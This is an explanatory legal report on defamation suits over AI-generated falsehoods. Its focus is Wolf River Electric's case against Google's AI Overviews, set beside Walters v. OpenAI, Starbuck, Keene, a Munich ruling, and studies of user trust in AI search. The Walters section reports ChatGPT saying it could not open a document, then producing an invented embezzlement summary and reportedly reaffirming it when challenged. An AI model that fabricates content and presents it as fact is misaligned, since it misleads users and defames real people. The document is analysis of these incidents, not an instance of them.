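Google has made much more detailed arguments in other lawsuits over its AI answers. Those arguments are the best available guide to what it might argue in Minnesota, but the false statements and the law differed in each case, and Google may choose other arguments there.

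### The case for treating an overview as search

Google set out this view most fully in the case of the two Munich publishers. According to the judgment of LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, Google said that it only operates a search engine that automatically shows users other people's information, and that it does not adopt this information as its own in an overview. It therefore argued that it should be liable only if someone had alerted it to an obvious violation of the law.

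The layout of an overview gives this view some support, because link symbols beside parts of the text open boxes of search results that may be relevant to those parts. When Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone, accused Google of diverting readers from news sites, Google similarly argued that overviews appear alongside ordinary results and that users can still click through to publishers' websites, according to Storyboard18's *Google seeks dismissal of Rolling Stone's publisher lawsuit over AI summaries* (2026). A federal judge dismissed Penske's suit on September 30, 2026, as The Business Times reported in *Google wins dismissal of Chegg, Penske Media lawsuits over AI overviews*. But that was an antitrust case, and the judge didn't have to decide who is responsible for a false overview.

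Overviews can also be useful in the kind of search that went wrong here. A Minnesota homeowner who has found a large hidden fee in a solar loan may not know that the state has sued the lender. They could learn this from an accurate overview, which could also link to the attorney general's announcement and include a number to call. The ordinary results contain the same information, but the homeowner would have to work out which of several press releases applies.

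Even the false summaries linked to pages, such as KROC's article, where a customer could have found the mistake. But the customer would first have needed a reason to doubt the summary.

In January 2026, Google told a federal judge in James Keene's Illinois lawsuit that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, given their disclaimers, as Mealey's reported in *Google: Disclaimers Mean Users Wouldn't Believe AI Overviews Convey Facts* (2026). Google also described overviews as starting points for research, according to Bot Mutiny.

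This is a little awkward for Google, because it also tells the public that overviews are reliable. After the Munich ruling, a spokesperson said "the overwhelming majority" of them provide accurate information, according to ASIS International. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a source can be right nearly every time and still carry a warning. But the more accurate overviews become, the harder it will be to argue that no reasonable person believes them.

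This view also holds that nobody at Google chose the words, which helps Google most against a charge of actual malice. Judge Adams (2026) explains in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* that a plaintiff suing an institution has to show actual malice in the people responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, those people are usually the reporter and the editor who read the sentence before it appeared, but an AI Overview normally has neither. The argument helps much less against a negligence claim, because engineers can design a system carelessly without seeing any particular sentence it produces.

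According to Search Engine Journal, a Google spokesperson said in December 2025 that when the feature misinterprets web content, the company uses those cases to improve its systems. This could be an advantage over an ordinary web page, which may stay false for years if its author refuses to change it. But Wolf River's executives say they tried Google's tools for correcting the problem without success, Bensinger reports.

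### Earlier rulings on search results

Courts have used Section 230 to protect search engines for about twenty years, at least for ordinary results. Nagel-Bennett (2024) contrasts those results with AI Overviews in *Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?*

In *Parker v. Google* (2006), a writer complained that the search results for his name amounted to an "unauthorized biography." A federal court in Pennsylvania ruled that Section 230 barred his defamation claim because other people had written the pages. An AI Overview about a person looks much more like a biography than a list of links does, so Parker's complaint might be harder to dismiss today.

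*O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, in which a search snippet joined a man's name to someone else's crime, is closer to Wolf River's case. The appeals court acknowledged that Google had made automated changes to the text, such as removing spaces, and had left the result up after O'Kroley complained. It treated both as ordinary editorial functions of a publisher, which Section 230 protects. If the same rule covered AI Overviews, Google could leave a false one up after a complaint and still be immune.

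*Marshall's Locksmith Service v. Google* (2019) might help Google even more, because it involved software that had produced something new. Locksmiths accused search companies of filling their online maps with scammers who pretended to be local businesses. Some scammers had given only a vague location, such as a telephone area code, and the software had turned it into an exact point on the map. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that Section 230 still protected the companies, because the points came from information the scammers had supplied. Google could argue that an overview also converts information from web pages into another form.

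However, the false impression began with the scammers, who had lied about being local, whereas no outside source is known to have made the false claim about Wolf River before Google did.

The federal appeals court that covers Minnesota has also read Section 230 broadly. In *Johnson v. Arden* (2010), it protected a company that hosted a website where users had posted attacks on two cat breeders. But users wrote those posts, so the court did not have to consider text composed by the company's own software.

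### The concern about withheld answers

If courts made Google liable for every false sentence about a business, Google might decide that some answers weren't worth the risk. If one in ten million of the feature's 2 billion monthly users saw a false accusation against a company, that would be 200 people a month. Few of those accusations would lead to a lawsuit, but Google couldn't predict which ones. The easiest precaution would be to show no overview when someone searches for lawsuits against a company, and homeowners would then lose the accurate answers too.

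Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, argues that AI search tools will also become more cautious and stop naming ambiguous businesses. Small companies would probably suffer most, because less is written about them and software has more trouble telling them apart. Wolf River might lose customers if Google became reluctant to mention it in an overview about solar installers near Minneapolis.

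Jess Miers raises a similar concern when she warns against overly broad exceptions to Section 230. Even scholars who think the law does not protect AI-generated content take the cost of lawsuits seriously. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer discuss whether cases like Starbuck's could expose AI companies to many expensive lawsuits.

A company that wins a defamation suit only after two years of document requests and testimony must still pay its lawyers, and in the United States it usually can't recover the money from the plaintiff. Google can afford this more easily than a new search company could. In *Kahl v. Bureau of National Affairs* (2017), which Adams quotes, a federal appeals court said that judges should quickly weed out weak defamation suits to give reporters and bloggers "breathing room".

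These are good arguments against strict liability, meaning liability without fault, but Wolf River doesn't need a court to impose it. Under a negligence standard, Google could still defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. If Google stopped showing overviews for these searches, its ordinary results would still include the attorney general's press releases, so customers would lose some convenience but could still find the information.

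The Munich case is also mildly reassuring. LG München I notes that by the time it ruled, similar searches produced a different overview, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in a similar context. Google had given a more accurate answer instead of withholding one. But this is only one example, and the publishers had already sent lawyers' letters, so it doesn't show what Google would do about millions of businesses that haven't complained.

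### The Munich ruling

In January 2026, someone searched for the Munich publishers' business together with the German word for a scam. One resulting overview began "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices", according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The overviews accused the publishers of luring customers into subscriptions, demanding payment from people who had already paid, and often changing their names. The overviews cited a law firm's warning about another company, UTS reports.

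Google argued that the publishers had not shown that these statements were false. It pointed to customers who complained online about subscriptions they had paid for and never received, unjustified demands for payment, and changes of name. It also said the publishers' complaints had not revealed an obvious violation, and that the overview had since changed, so there was no risk of repetition. Google added that users largely knew AI-generated information was unreliable and could check it through the links (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

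On May 28, 2026, the court ruled mainly for the publishers. It held that the overviews were Google's own content, not just search results, and that Google was directly responsible for them. It also denied Google the protections that EU law gives companies that host other people's content. Germany's highest civil court had previously treated search engines as only indirectly responsible for the results and autocomplete suggestions they displayed. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) therefore describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual.

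So reports that the judges' main reason was that the AI had made new statements that did not appear in the search results. Readers could understand the overview without opening a link, so their ability to check it against the links did not excuse Google. The judges observed that Google had undercut its own feature by calling its answers largely untrustworthy. They also noted that if Google weren't responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue, since the other websites hadn't made the accusations. Volokh makes almost the same argument about Section 230.

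The court issued a preliminary injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. But it left out two of the accusations the publishers had asked it to ban, including a claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in dubious ways, and Google has to pay only 80% of the court costs. A Google spokesperson said the case was about "specific and narrow" errors and that the company planned to appeal.

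A Minnesota judge might find the German court's reasoning about authorship persuasive, but the claims are quite different. A German court can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding that the company was careless, and this one awarded no damages. Wolf River is seeking damages, which require proof of fault, and it also has to overcome Section 230, which has no German counterpart.

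### The Delaware ruling in *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck first complained about Bard in 2023, but his lawsuit is over 22 answers that he says Google's AI tools gave between August and October 2025. They included false claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, had taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, and had shot a man in the leg. He says the AI also invented sources. Google has not claimed that any of the statements are true.

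When Google asked the court to dismiss the case in November 2025, it said Starbuck had misused its tools to make them hallucinate and that his lawsuit "fails to name a single person who was actually misled", according to Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*. Its legal arguments were that he had not identified who received the statements, shown actual malice, or described any harm recognized by Tennessee law, which Google says applies. Google did not raise Section 230, and it assumed for the purposes of the motion that an AI system's output can be defamatory.

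On July 24, 2026, Adams rejected all three arguments. At this stage, Delaware judges must accept a plaintiff's factual claims and ask only whether success is possible, even if unlikely. Adams applied this very low standard to Starbuck's claim that Google's AI had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from the AI itself. Google reasonably objected that he was relying on an AI he accused of habitually making false statements. Adams allowed the figure because it was at least possible that the AI tracked its users and had counted correctly.

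Adams also put off deciding what effect Google's warnings had, because the complaint did not mention them and Google had not established which warnings appeared to which readers. On actual malice, she gave weight to two letters that Google's legal department received before any of the 22 answers. Google objected that lawyers don't control the AI's output. Adams replied that managing such tools is "certainly a team effort" and that evidence could show who was responsible.

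The case can now move to discovery, in which the parties exchange documents and question witnesses. Adams has not found Google liable, and Claims Journal notes that she left the most novel questions undecided. Google argued that Starbuck had named no misled reader. That argument would be harder to make against Wolf River, which says a customer sent its sales representative a screenshot of the false claim.

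### The Illinois ruling in *Keene v. Google*

Keene's case is more like Wolf River's because it concerns AI Overviews and a source that apparently did not support them. According to his complaint, overviews in May 2025 cited Wikipedia in saying that he was serving life in prison, and later said that the sentence was for murdering three women. He says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. Google relied on its warning that AI "may include mistakes".

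In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. Bot Mutiny reports that he treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a disputed fact. He therefore didn't have to decide whether a clearly visible warning would defeat the claim. Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, alleging that another overview had called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" as recently as late September. Google had not responded when Bot Mutiny reported on the amended complaint.

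Two other lawsuits over AI Overviews are pending, one by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac in Ontario and one by a Utah man named Murray, both over false accusations of sex crimes.

### How much the rulings matter in Minnesota

None of these decisions binds a Minnesota state court. The Delaware and Illinois rulings also do not establish that Google defamed anyone, because both judges decided only whether the cases could continue. Google may still win either case when the plaintiffs have to produce evidence.

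Wolf River may benefit from a similarly forgiving standard. In *Walsh v. U.S. Bank* (2014), Minnesota's supreme court kept its own rule instead of adopting the stricter federal test. Under that rule, a claim survives if any evidence consistent with the plaintiff's theory could support it. Google filed an answer without first getting the case dismissed, but it could still ask for judgment based on the written claims alone. A judge would probably have to accept, at that stage, Wolf River's allegation that Google's software created the false statements.

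Section 230 would be a more serious test once there is evidence about how Google generated the summaries. The Delaware ruling offers no guidance on it, and the Munich court applied different law. Google's records might show which pages its software retrieved when the false claim first appeared. If one of those pages already said the attorney general had sued Wolf River, the summary would look much more like a report of someone else's error, and the older search cases would help Google far more.

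## Whether people believe a search summary more readily than a chatbot

Even if a court decides that Google wrote the false summaries, Google can argue that reasonable readers would not have taken them as fact. It has already made this argument about AI Overviews in James Keene's case. OpenAI won with a similar argument in *Walters v. OpenAI*, radio host Mark Walters's Georgia lawsuit over ChatGPT's false claim about embezzlement. The journalist who received that claim had good reasons to doubt it, whereas Wolf River says its customers found a false claim on Google and took their business elsewhere.

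It's harder to say how much of this difference comes from the product and how much from the readers. There is good evidence that links make people trust AI answers more and that very few people open them. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether people believe the same false accusation more readily in an AI Overview than in a chatbot's reply.

### What ChatGPT told a journalist

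Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the gun website AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit in which the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, accused Washington state's attorney general of harassing it over its political views. Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. He sat on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its media spokespeople, according to law professor Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025). Riehl also had a press release about the suit and a copy of the complaint, according to *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a summary of the ruling by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

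Riehl began by pasting parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint and asked for a summary of the whole document. ChatGPT answered that it had no internet connection and could not open documents. Riehl kept trying, and it eventually produced a summary anyway. The summary said the lawsuit was about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, whom ChatGPT identified as Walters.

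Walters alleged that ChatGPT's replies reaffirmed its statements as accurate when Riehl questioned them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*. Riehl testified that he did not believe the answer at first and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. He never published the answer, the ABA Journal reports.

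### Why Walters lost

Judge Tracie Cason let the case go forward in January 2024, when she had only Walters's allegations to consider. On May 19, 2025, with testimony from both sides available, she granted OpenAI summary judgment, so the company won without a trial. She gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

One ground was that ChatGPT's answer had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, a plaintiff must show that readers could reasonably understand a statement as describing actual facts. Cason considered "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position", so she could take into account what Riehl knew and had seen. OpenAI's terms of use warned that ChatGPT could be inaccurate, and Riehl knew from experience that it made things up. ChatGPT had also warned him that it couldn't open the link and had no information about the period in which the foundation sued, according to AEI, a Washington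 think tank. An expert for OpenAI testified about "contradictions and other red flags" in the output, the ABA Journal reported.

Cason also relied on the fact that Riehl hadn't believed the claim. As PPC Land quotes her, a statement is not defamatory if the person who reads it "does not subjectively believe it to be factual". This differs from asking what a reasonable reader would believe, because the actual reader may be more gullible or more suspicious. Under the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, a statement can be defamatory if it tends to harm someone's reputation, even if it didn't. A Minnesota judge could therefore agree with Cason about reasonable readers and still reject her point about Riehl's own beliefs.

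Cason's second reason was that Walters had no testimony, documents or expert report showing that OpenAI had been careless. He argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent because OpenAI knew it would sometimes produce false statements. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took, which is strict liability, not negligence. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not contradict this. Cason also found that Walters was a public figure, partly because his radio program reached 1.2 million people in each 15-minute segment. He therefore needed clear and convincing evidence of actual malice, which is harder to prove than the negligence he had failed to show.

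The last reason was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted under oath that ChatGPT's answer hadn't harmed him and that he wasn't seeking compensation for actual harm. He asked the court to presume harm instead, because the false claim accused him of a crime, but Cason ruled that his admission had rebutted any such presumption. He couldn't get punitive damages either, because he had not asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, as Georgia law requires, and had not shown actual malice.

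Goldman thinks Walters should have dropped the case once he admitted he had suffered no damages, and that such a weak case offers limited guidance for others. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, considers the case worth revisiting partly because of the questions it left open. For Wolf River, the most important of these is how much a general warning should count. Goldman points out that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, there is little point in suing over a chatbot's false statements.

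Walters had raised the same problem before the ruling, in a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). He called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", who admits that a story may not be true and then tells it anyway. This is a good argument against general disclaimers, since defamation law has never let people spread an accusation just because they first say they aren't sure of it. It is less convincing when applied to Riehl's exchange, because ChatGPT's output had included a warning about the specific document he was asking it to summarize.

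### Riehl and Wolf River's customers

The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* lists four facts that Cason emphasized: ChatGPT's warning that it couldn't open the document, OpenAI's terms of use, Riehl's copy of the real complaint, and his quick discovery that the answer was false. By Wolf River's account, its customers' situation differed from Riehl's on at least three of these points.

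The customers had no warning that Google's software lacked the information it needed. The overview that best matches their complaints opened with "According to recent news reports" and linked to a newspaper, a radio station and the attorney general's office, so they had good reason to think it was based on a source about a lawsuit.

They also had no document to check the overview against, because there was no complaint against Wolf River. Riehl, by contrast, could open the real complaint and see that Walters wasn't in it.

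They apparently didn't discover the error. If they testify that they believed the overviews, Wolf River should be able to meet either of Cason's tests. So far, only Wolf River has publicly described what they believed.

The fourth fact, about general warnings, is closer. Google attached a notice to some of the overviews, although Wolf River Electric calls it "concealed". Google's help pages also warn of mistakes, but someone looking up a contractor has little reason to read them first.

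*Walters* doesn't bind a Minnesota court, and a judge who found it persuasive could still rule for Wolf River. This is because Cason was deciding what a reasonable person in Riehl's position would have believed, and few homeowners are in a similar position.

### The two products compared

Riehl and the customers also used different products. The table lists the main differences between AI Overviews and the version of ChatGPT that Riehl used, and how strong the evidence is that each difference affects whether people believe a false statement.

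| Feature | Wolf River's overviews | ChatGPT's answer to Riehl | Evidence of an effect on belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for AI text | None needed; the overview appeared after a Google search | Riehl chose to use a chatbot | Plausible |
| Position | Above the ordinary results | In a chat window, with no competing results | Good for ordinary links; plausible for overviews |
| Sources | Links to news, government and review pages | None that supported the accusation | Good |
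| Warnings | One general notice, after a click | General warnings, and others about this request | Good for specific warnings; weak for general ones |
| Variation | Different details in different searches | An accurate summary, then a false one | Plausible |
| Reader's purpose | Deciding whether to hire a company | Summarizing a document he already had | Plausible |
| Number of readers | Unknown | One | None, but more readers can mean more harm |

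People who open ChatGPT know that a machine will write the answer, but someone who searches Google for a company may only want its website or some reviews, and gets the AI text as well. They might mistake the overview for one of the quoted snippets that Google had placed in the same spot for years. That seems likely to make people less cautious, though it depends on how well they recognize the "AI Overview" label, which will change as the feature becomes more familiar.

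PPC Land describes a more extreme example. The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft and an Indian news outlet after an article on Microsoft's MSN site falsely claimed that he was on trial for sexual misconduct. The outlet had used an AI chatbot to produce the article, which MSN displayed with Fanning's photograph. It would have looked like ordinary news. An AI Overview falls between that article and Riehl's chat, since Google labels it as AI-generated but the reader didn't ask for it.

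The evidence about position comes mostly from research on ordinary links. For *In Google We Trust*, Pan, Hembrooke, Joachims and colleagues (2007) tracked the eye movements of a small group of university students as they searched, and secretly changed the order of Google's results for some of them. The students still favored links near the top, even when the extracts there were less relevant. They seemed to treat a high position as a sign of quality. An overview sits above all of these links, so readers may favor it for the same reason, although Google doesn't choose its wording by ranking finished pages. The study is also nearly twenty years old and looked at how students chose links, so it can't show how much people trust AI summaries today.

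Variation between answers could make people more or less likely to believe them. Riehl saw ChatGPT produce an accurate summary and then one that contradicted it, which gave him another reason for doubt. A customer who saw only one of Google's overviews didn't have that clue. If the non-profit that left Wolf River because of "several lawsuits" mistook different versions for separate cases, the inconsistency made the company look worse without making the overviews look unreliable.

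A homeowner who checks a contractor before signing is looking for reasons not to sign, such as a fraud suit by the state. They may also know from the news that the attorney general has sued solar companies. Riehl, by contrast, knew enough about the foundation, Walters and the lawsuit for an embezzlement charge to seem strange. This difference in what the readers knew could easily matter more than the design of the two products.

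A larger audience makes it more likely that a customer will read a false statement, though it doesn't make the statement more defamatory. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2025 that AI Overviews had 2 billion monthly users, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that October. Monthly and weekly figures aren't directly comparable, but both audiences are clearly very large. Neither figure helps much in estimating how many people searched for a solar company in Isanti, Minnesota.

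### The warning behind "Show more"

Wolf River Electric argues that most people would never see the notice that "Generative AI is experimental", because Google showed it only to those who clicked "Show more". The losses the company describes fit this argument fairly well. The concerns of the customer with the $150,000 contract all appear in the opening sentence of the first overview, and the screenshot sent by another customer, as the company describes it, also matches that sentence. Both customers could probably have read everything that worried them without expanding the overview.

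Even a customer who clicked would have found no particular reason to doubt the lawsuit, although the notice mentioned legal advice, which suggests that Google's software had classified the subject as legal. Google could reasonably answer that most adults have heard by now that AI makes mistakes. But ChatGPT's warning to Riehl that it couldn't open his link was much more useful, because it identified what might be wrong with the answer he was about to get.

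Google has since used a clearer warning, the "may include mistakes" notice that it relied on in Keene's case. The notice is still general, and would be the same whether an overview gave a company's correct telephone number or falsely reported a lawsuit against it.

Experiments suggest that warnings can work when they're about a particular answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them access to answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, participants agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A notice at the bottom of a collapsed box would probably have less effect than doubt expressed in the answer itself.

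Another experiment is closer to Wolf River's situation because it was about shopping. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between cars using either an ordinary search engine or an AI search tool. The AI group finished faster and did about as well when the tool gave correct information, but many relied on it even when it was wrong. In a second experiment, the researchers color-coded information that might be unreliable, and people noticed errors much more often.

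The participants were not spending their own money, and people about to sign a $40,000 contract may check more carefully. But the result gives some support to Wolf River's account of how its customers behaved. It also weakens the argument that people automatically discount AI answers because everyone knows they can be wrong.

### How often people open the links

Google can point out that an AI Overview, unlike the answer Riehl received, has links that let readers check it. The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears* (2025) is the best-known evidence on whether they do. Pew analyzed the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to share them. Wolf River printed the overviews and lost the four customers in its complaint that same month.

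The participants made 68,879 different Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI summary. Pew compared what people did on pages with and without a summary.

| What the person did | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% of visits | Not applicable |
| Stopped browsing altogether | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

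If people who saw the false claim about Wolf River behaved the same way, one in 100 would have opened a page cited in the overview. Fewer than one in 10 would have opened an ordinary result, and some of them would have chosen a page with nothing about lawsuits.

However, Pew observed people's searches and did not control who saw a summary. Google is more likely to show summaries for long searches and for questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. Google criticized Pew's methodology and said the searches weren't representative. PPC Land also cites an analysis by the search marketing company Ahrefs, which compared March 2024 with March 2025 and found that overviews had reduced clicks on top-ranking websites by 34.5%. The two studies used different methods, so Pew's choice of searches is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

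Neither study measured belief. Someone who doesn't click may trust the summary, or may distrust it and not care enough to check. Most searches have low stakes, and a person who wants to know an actor's age has less reason to open a source than someone who has just read that the state is suing their contractor. The 1% figure is probably too low for Wolf River's customers, but there is no public data on how often people open the links when an overview accuses a company of fraud.

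Opening a link wouldn't always have helped. The KROC article could have revealed the mistake, but the newspaper article covers both a real state lawsuit and a homeowner's complaint about Wolf River. Someone reading it in a hurry could easily have become more convinced that the company was in trouble with the state.

### Trust in AI answers and in their links

Li and Aral (2025) tested trust more directly in *Human Trust in AI Search*, a randomized experiment on a large sample chosen to represent the US population. Participants saw either ordinary search results or AI-generated answers, and the researchers varied how the AI answers looked.

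On average, participants trusted the AI answers less than the ordinary search results. This is some of the best evidence for Google's view, because it suggests that people are at least somewhat cautious when they know AI wrote the text. But reference links made participants trust the AI answers more, even when the links were wrong or the AI had invented them.

The overviews about Wolf River had this defect, while the version of ChatGPT that Riehl used gave no comparable evidence for its claim about Walters. The links therefore have the strongest experimental support of any difference between the two products, and they favor Wolf River's argument.

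Li and Aral also found that highlighting how confident the AI was in each part of its answer made people less willing to trust and share the information, whether the confidence shown was high or low. Better labels may therefore not solve the problem, because they may make readers suspicious of accurate answers too. Spatharioti and colleagues had better results with their colors, perhaps because they used them to help people find specific errors in a purchasing task.

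Pew reported in *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* (2025) that 53% of adults who had seen AI summaries had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot. Google could use the 6% to argue that almost nobody takes an overview at face value. Wolf River could answer that about half of the people who read the false claim would have given it some weight. A general question about trust can't settle this, because an overview with a named official, a date and a list of charges may be more convincing than the average one.

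To compare the products properly, researchers would have to show people the same false accusation in three forms: an overview above search results, a chatbot's reply with the same links, and a chatbot's reply with no links. They could then ask each person whether they believed it and would still hire the company. Li and Aral compared AI search with ordinary search, so their results can't show whether a chatbot with links would have done Wolf River just as much damage.

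### A customer can leave without being sure

Even a skeptical customer might have canceled. Suppose a homeowner has similar bids from two installers, each for $40,000, and then reads that the attorney general is suing one of them. The homeowner thinks there is only a 10% chance that this is true, but expects that a dishonest installer would cost them $20,000 in repairs and legal trouble. The expected cost is $2,000, so it makes sense to choose the other installer unless the accused one is at least that much cheaper or clearly better in some other way.

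Riehl was summarizing a lawsuit, so once he had doubts, the obvious thing to do was check. The homeowner has another option, which is to hire someone else, and that takes less effort than finding out who is right. According to PPC Land, Wolf River's Justin Nielsen told The New York Times that after customers see a warning sign like this, it is "damn near impossible to win them back".

The low trust reported in surveys is therefore weaker evidence for Google than it first appears, because an accusation can cost a company a sale even if most readers consider it unlikely. But losing sales this way could complicate Wolf River's case if a court followed Cason's view that the reader must believe the statement. If a customer testified, "I didn't really believe it, but I didn't want to take the risk," that would help show that the company lost business but would be poor evidence that the customer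 believed the claim. The Restatement's rule seems better suited to a case like this, because a statement that makes customers afraid to hire a company has damaged its reputation whether or not they are certain it is true.

### Chatbots that search, and a search engine that chats

Not everyone who used ChatGPT in 2023 was as skeptical as Riehl. In *Mata v. Avianca* that year, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it said yes. He later testified that he had mistaken ChatGPT for a "super search engine". The judge imposed a $5,000 fine. The lawyer believed ChatGPT even though he had chosen to use it, had legal databases to check its answers, and was risking his professional reputation. Riehl may have been harder to fool than most people.

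The lawyer's description of ChatGPT was wrong in 2023 but would be closer to the truth now. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in October 2024, with links to sources. Someone who asks it today whether the attorney general has sued Wolf River might get an answer based on recent web pages, much like an overview. That answer would not need a warning that ChatGPT lacked internet access or that the lawsuit was too recent. Those two limits of the older product were among the facts that helped OpenAI most against Walters.

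In 2025 Google introduced AI Mode, a part of Google Search where people can ask questions and follow-ups as they would with a chatbot, and made it available throughout the United States that May. Since January 2026 people have also been able to ask a follow-up question from an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode. A customer who saw the false lawsuit claim in an overview they didn't ask for could now go on to discuss it with a chatbot.

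These changes weaken the argument that search summaries are a special case. If links make people trust an answer, they should have much the same effect when a chatbot provides them. An overview still appears without a request and sits above the ordinary results, but the evidence that these differences affect belief is weaker. Wolf River would do better to rely on what its customers saw in March 2025, which was a confident statement with reputable sources and no visible warning, than on a general claim that people believe Google more than ChatGPT.

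## What Google knew and what it could have prevented

Google isn't liable for defamation unless it was at fault, even if customers believed the false claim about Wolf River and left because of it. Wolf River accuses Google of publishing the claim deliberately. Carelessness would be much easier to prove, but it might not support damages close to what Wolf River wants. The case therefore depends heavily on whether anyone at Google knew about this false claim while customers were still reading it.

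### Fault when no person wrote the sentence

When a newspaper gets something wrong, a jury can ask what the reporter checked. Probably nobody at Google checked anything about Wolf River before the overviews appeared, so a jury would have to look at how engineers designed the system, why managers released it, and what staff did when someone complained.

The design issue is whether reasonable engineers would have included a safeguard that caught this mistake. Lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is worth taking if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Google could have had software compare each accusation with the page linked beside it. This check would use computing time and sometimes remove a true sentence, but one false accusation can cost a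 contractor a $40,000 sale.

Google's 2022 change to featured snippets shows that it knew searches with false premises could mislead its software, and that it had a partial remedy for that older feature. *Sufficient Context*, a paper written partly by Google researchers, also tested a way to make language models decline to answer more often when the retrieved text wasn't good enough. Among the questions the models still answered, the share they got right rose by 2% to 10%. This modest gain doesn't show that the method would have worked at the scale of Google Search.

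Wolf River could also argue that Google was careless to release a feature it knew would make mistakes. The judge in *Walters* rejected a broad version of this argument, so Wolf River would need a narrower one. It could argue, for example, that Google tested how often overviews falsely accused businesses and released the feature despite bad results, or that Google never tested this. Either, if true, would be better evidence of negligence than an overall error rate.

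Google's own rules for AI Overviews could also matter. Its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in May 2024 that the company aimed not to show overviews for hard news, where being current and factual is important. A state's lawsuit against a contractor seems fairly close to hard news, although Google could reply that a search about one small company isn't a search for news.

Google's actions after a complaint are easier to judge, because by then someone at the company may have read the false sentence and decided what to do about it.

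### When Google learned of the claim

| Date | Event | Where the account comes from |
|---|---|---|
| September 2, 2024 | Wolf River employees find the false claim | Wolf River's complaint |
| Before the lawsuit, with no dates given | Wolf River tries Google's correction tools, without success | New York Times report |
| March 14, 2025 | Google receives the complaint and a letter about $24.7 million in losses | Federal court's order |
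| April 22, 2025 | Google denies that the summary "remains online and continues to harm Wolf River" | Google's answer |
| May 23, 2025 | Wolf River says the false claims are still online | Amended complaint |
| November 10 or 11, 2025 | A search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produces the claim | New York Times report and PPC Land |

The last date is uncertain because the New York Times report, as carried by The Star, gives only "Monday", which was November 10, while PPC Land gives November 11.

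Google clearly had notice from March 14, 2025, but whether it had notice in the 193 days before that is harder to assess. Neither the original nor the amended complaint mentions any report to Google before the lawsuit. This is surprising because Wolf River Electric pleads actual malice in the amended complaint, and a clear warning that Google ignored would be some of the best evidence for it.

The reports may have been too vague to be worth mentioning. The company's printouts show a "Send feedback" link at the bottom of Google's results pages, and Google's help page on autocomplete says users can report some predictions. Google also accepts formal requests to remove content for legal reasons. Google would have learned very little from a click on a feedback link, but it would have learned nearly everything it needed to know from a formal request that included the search, the false sentence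 and a link to the attorney general's list of defendants.

The public record doesn't show which tools the executives used, when they used them or what they wrote. Wolf River should have copies of anything detailed that it sent, and Google's records would show whether a person read it.

Google's spokesman, Jose Castañeda, told The New York Times that the company "acted quickly to fix it" once it learned of the problem. He didn't say when Google found out or what it fixed. If he meant that Google acted after it received the lawsuit, either nobody at Google had read the earlier reports or those reports hadn't explained the problem. If Google learned of the false claim in 2024, it's hard to see how it acted quickly, because customers were still reading it in March 2025.

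Google's denial in April is also ambiguous. The sentence it denied alleged both that the summary was still online and that it was still doing harm, and Google may have disputed only one of these allegations. The search in November used a different phrase from those in the complaint, so Google may have fixed the searches it knew about and missed this one. Castañeda's statement would then be accurate, even though the fix was incomplete.

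The lack of a documented report could also support Google's defense that Wolf River failed to limit its losses. Writing to Google's legal department would have been an obvious step in September 2024. If Wolf River waited six months to do so, Google could argue that it shouldn't have to pay for all the sales lost in between.

### What a warning changes

Volokh argued in *Large Libel Models?* that a jury could find actual malice if a company is warned about a specific falsehood its system produces and keeps publishing it without trying to stop it. Without such a warning, the company knows only that its system makes mistakes. Software has no state of mind, but that is much less of a difficulty once a person at the company has read the warning.

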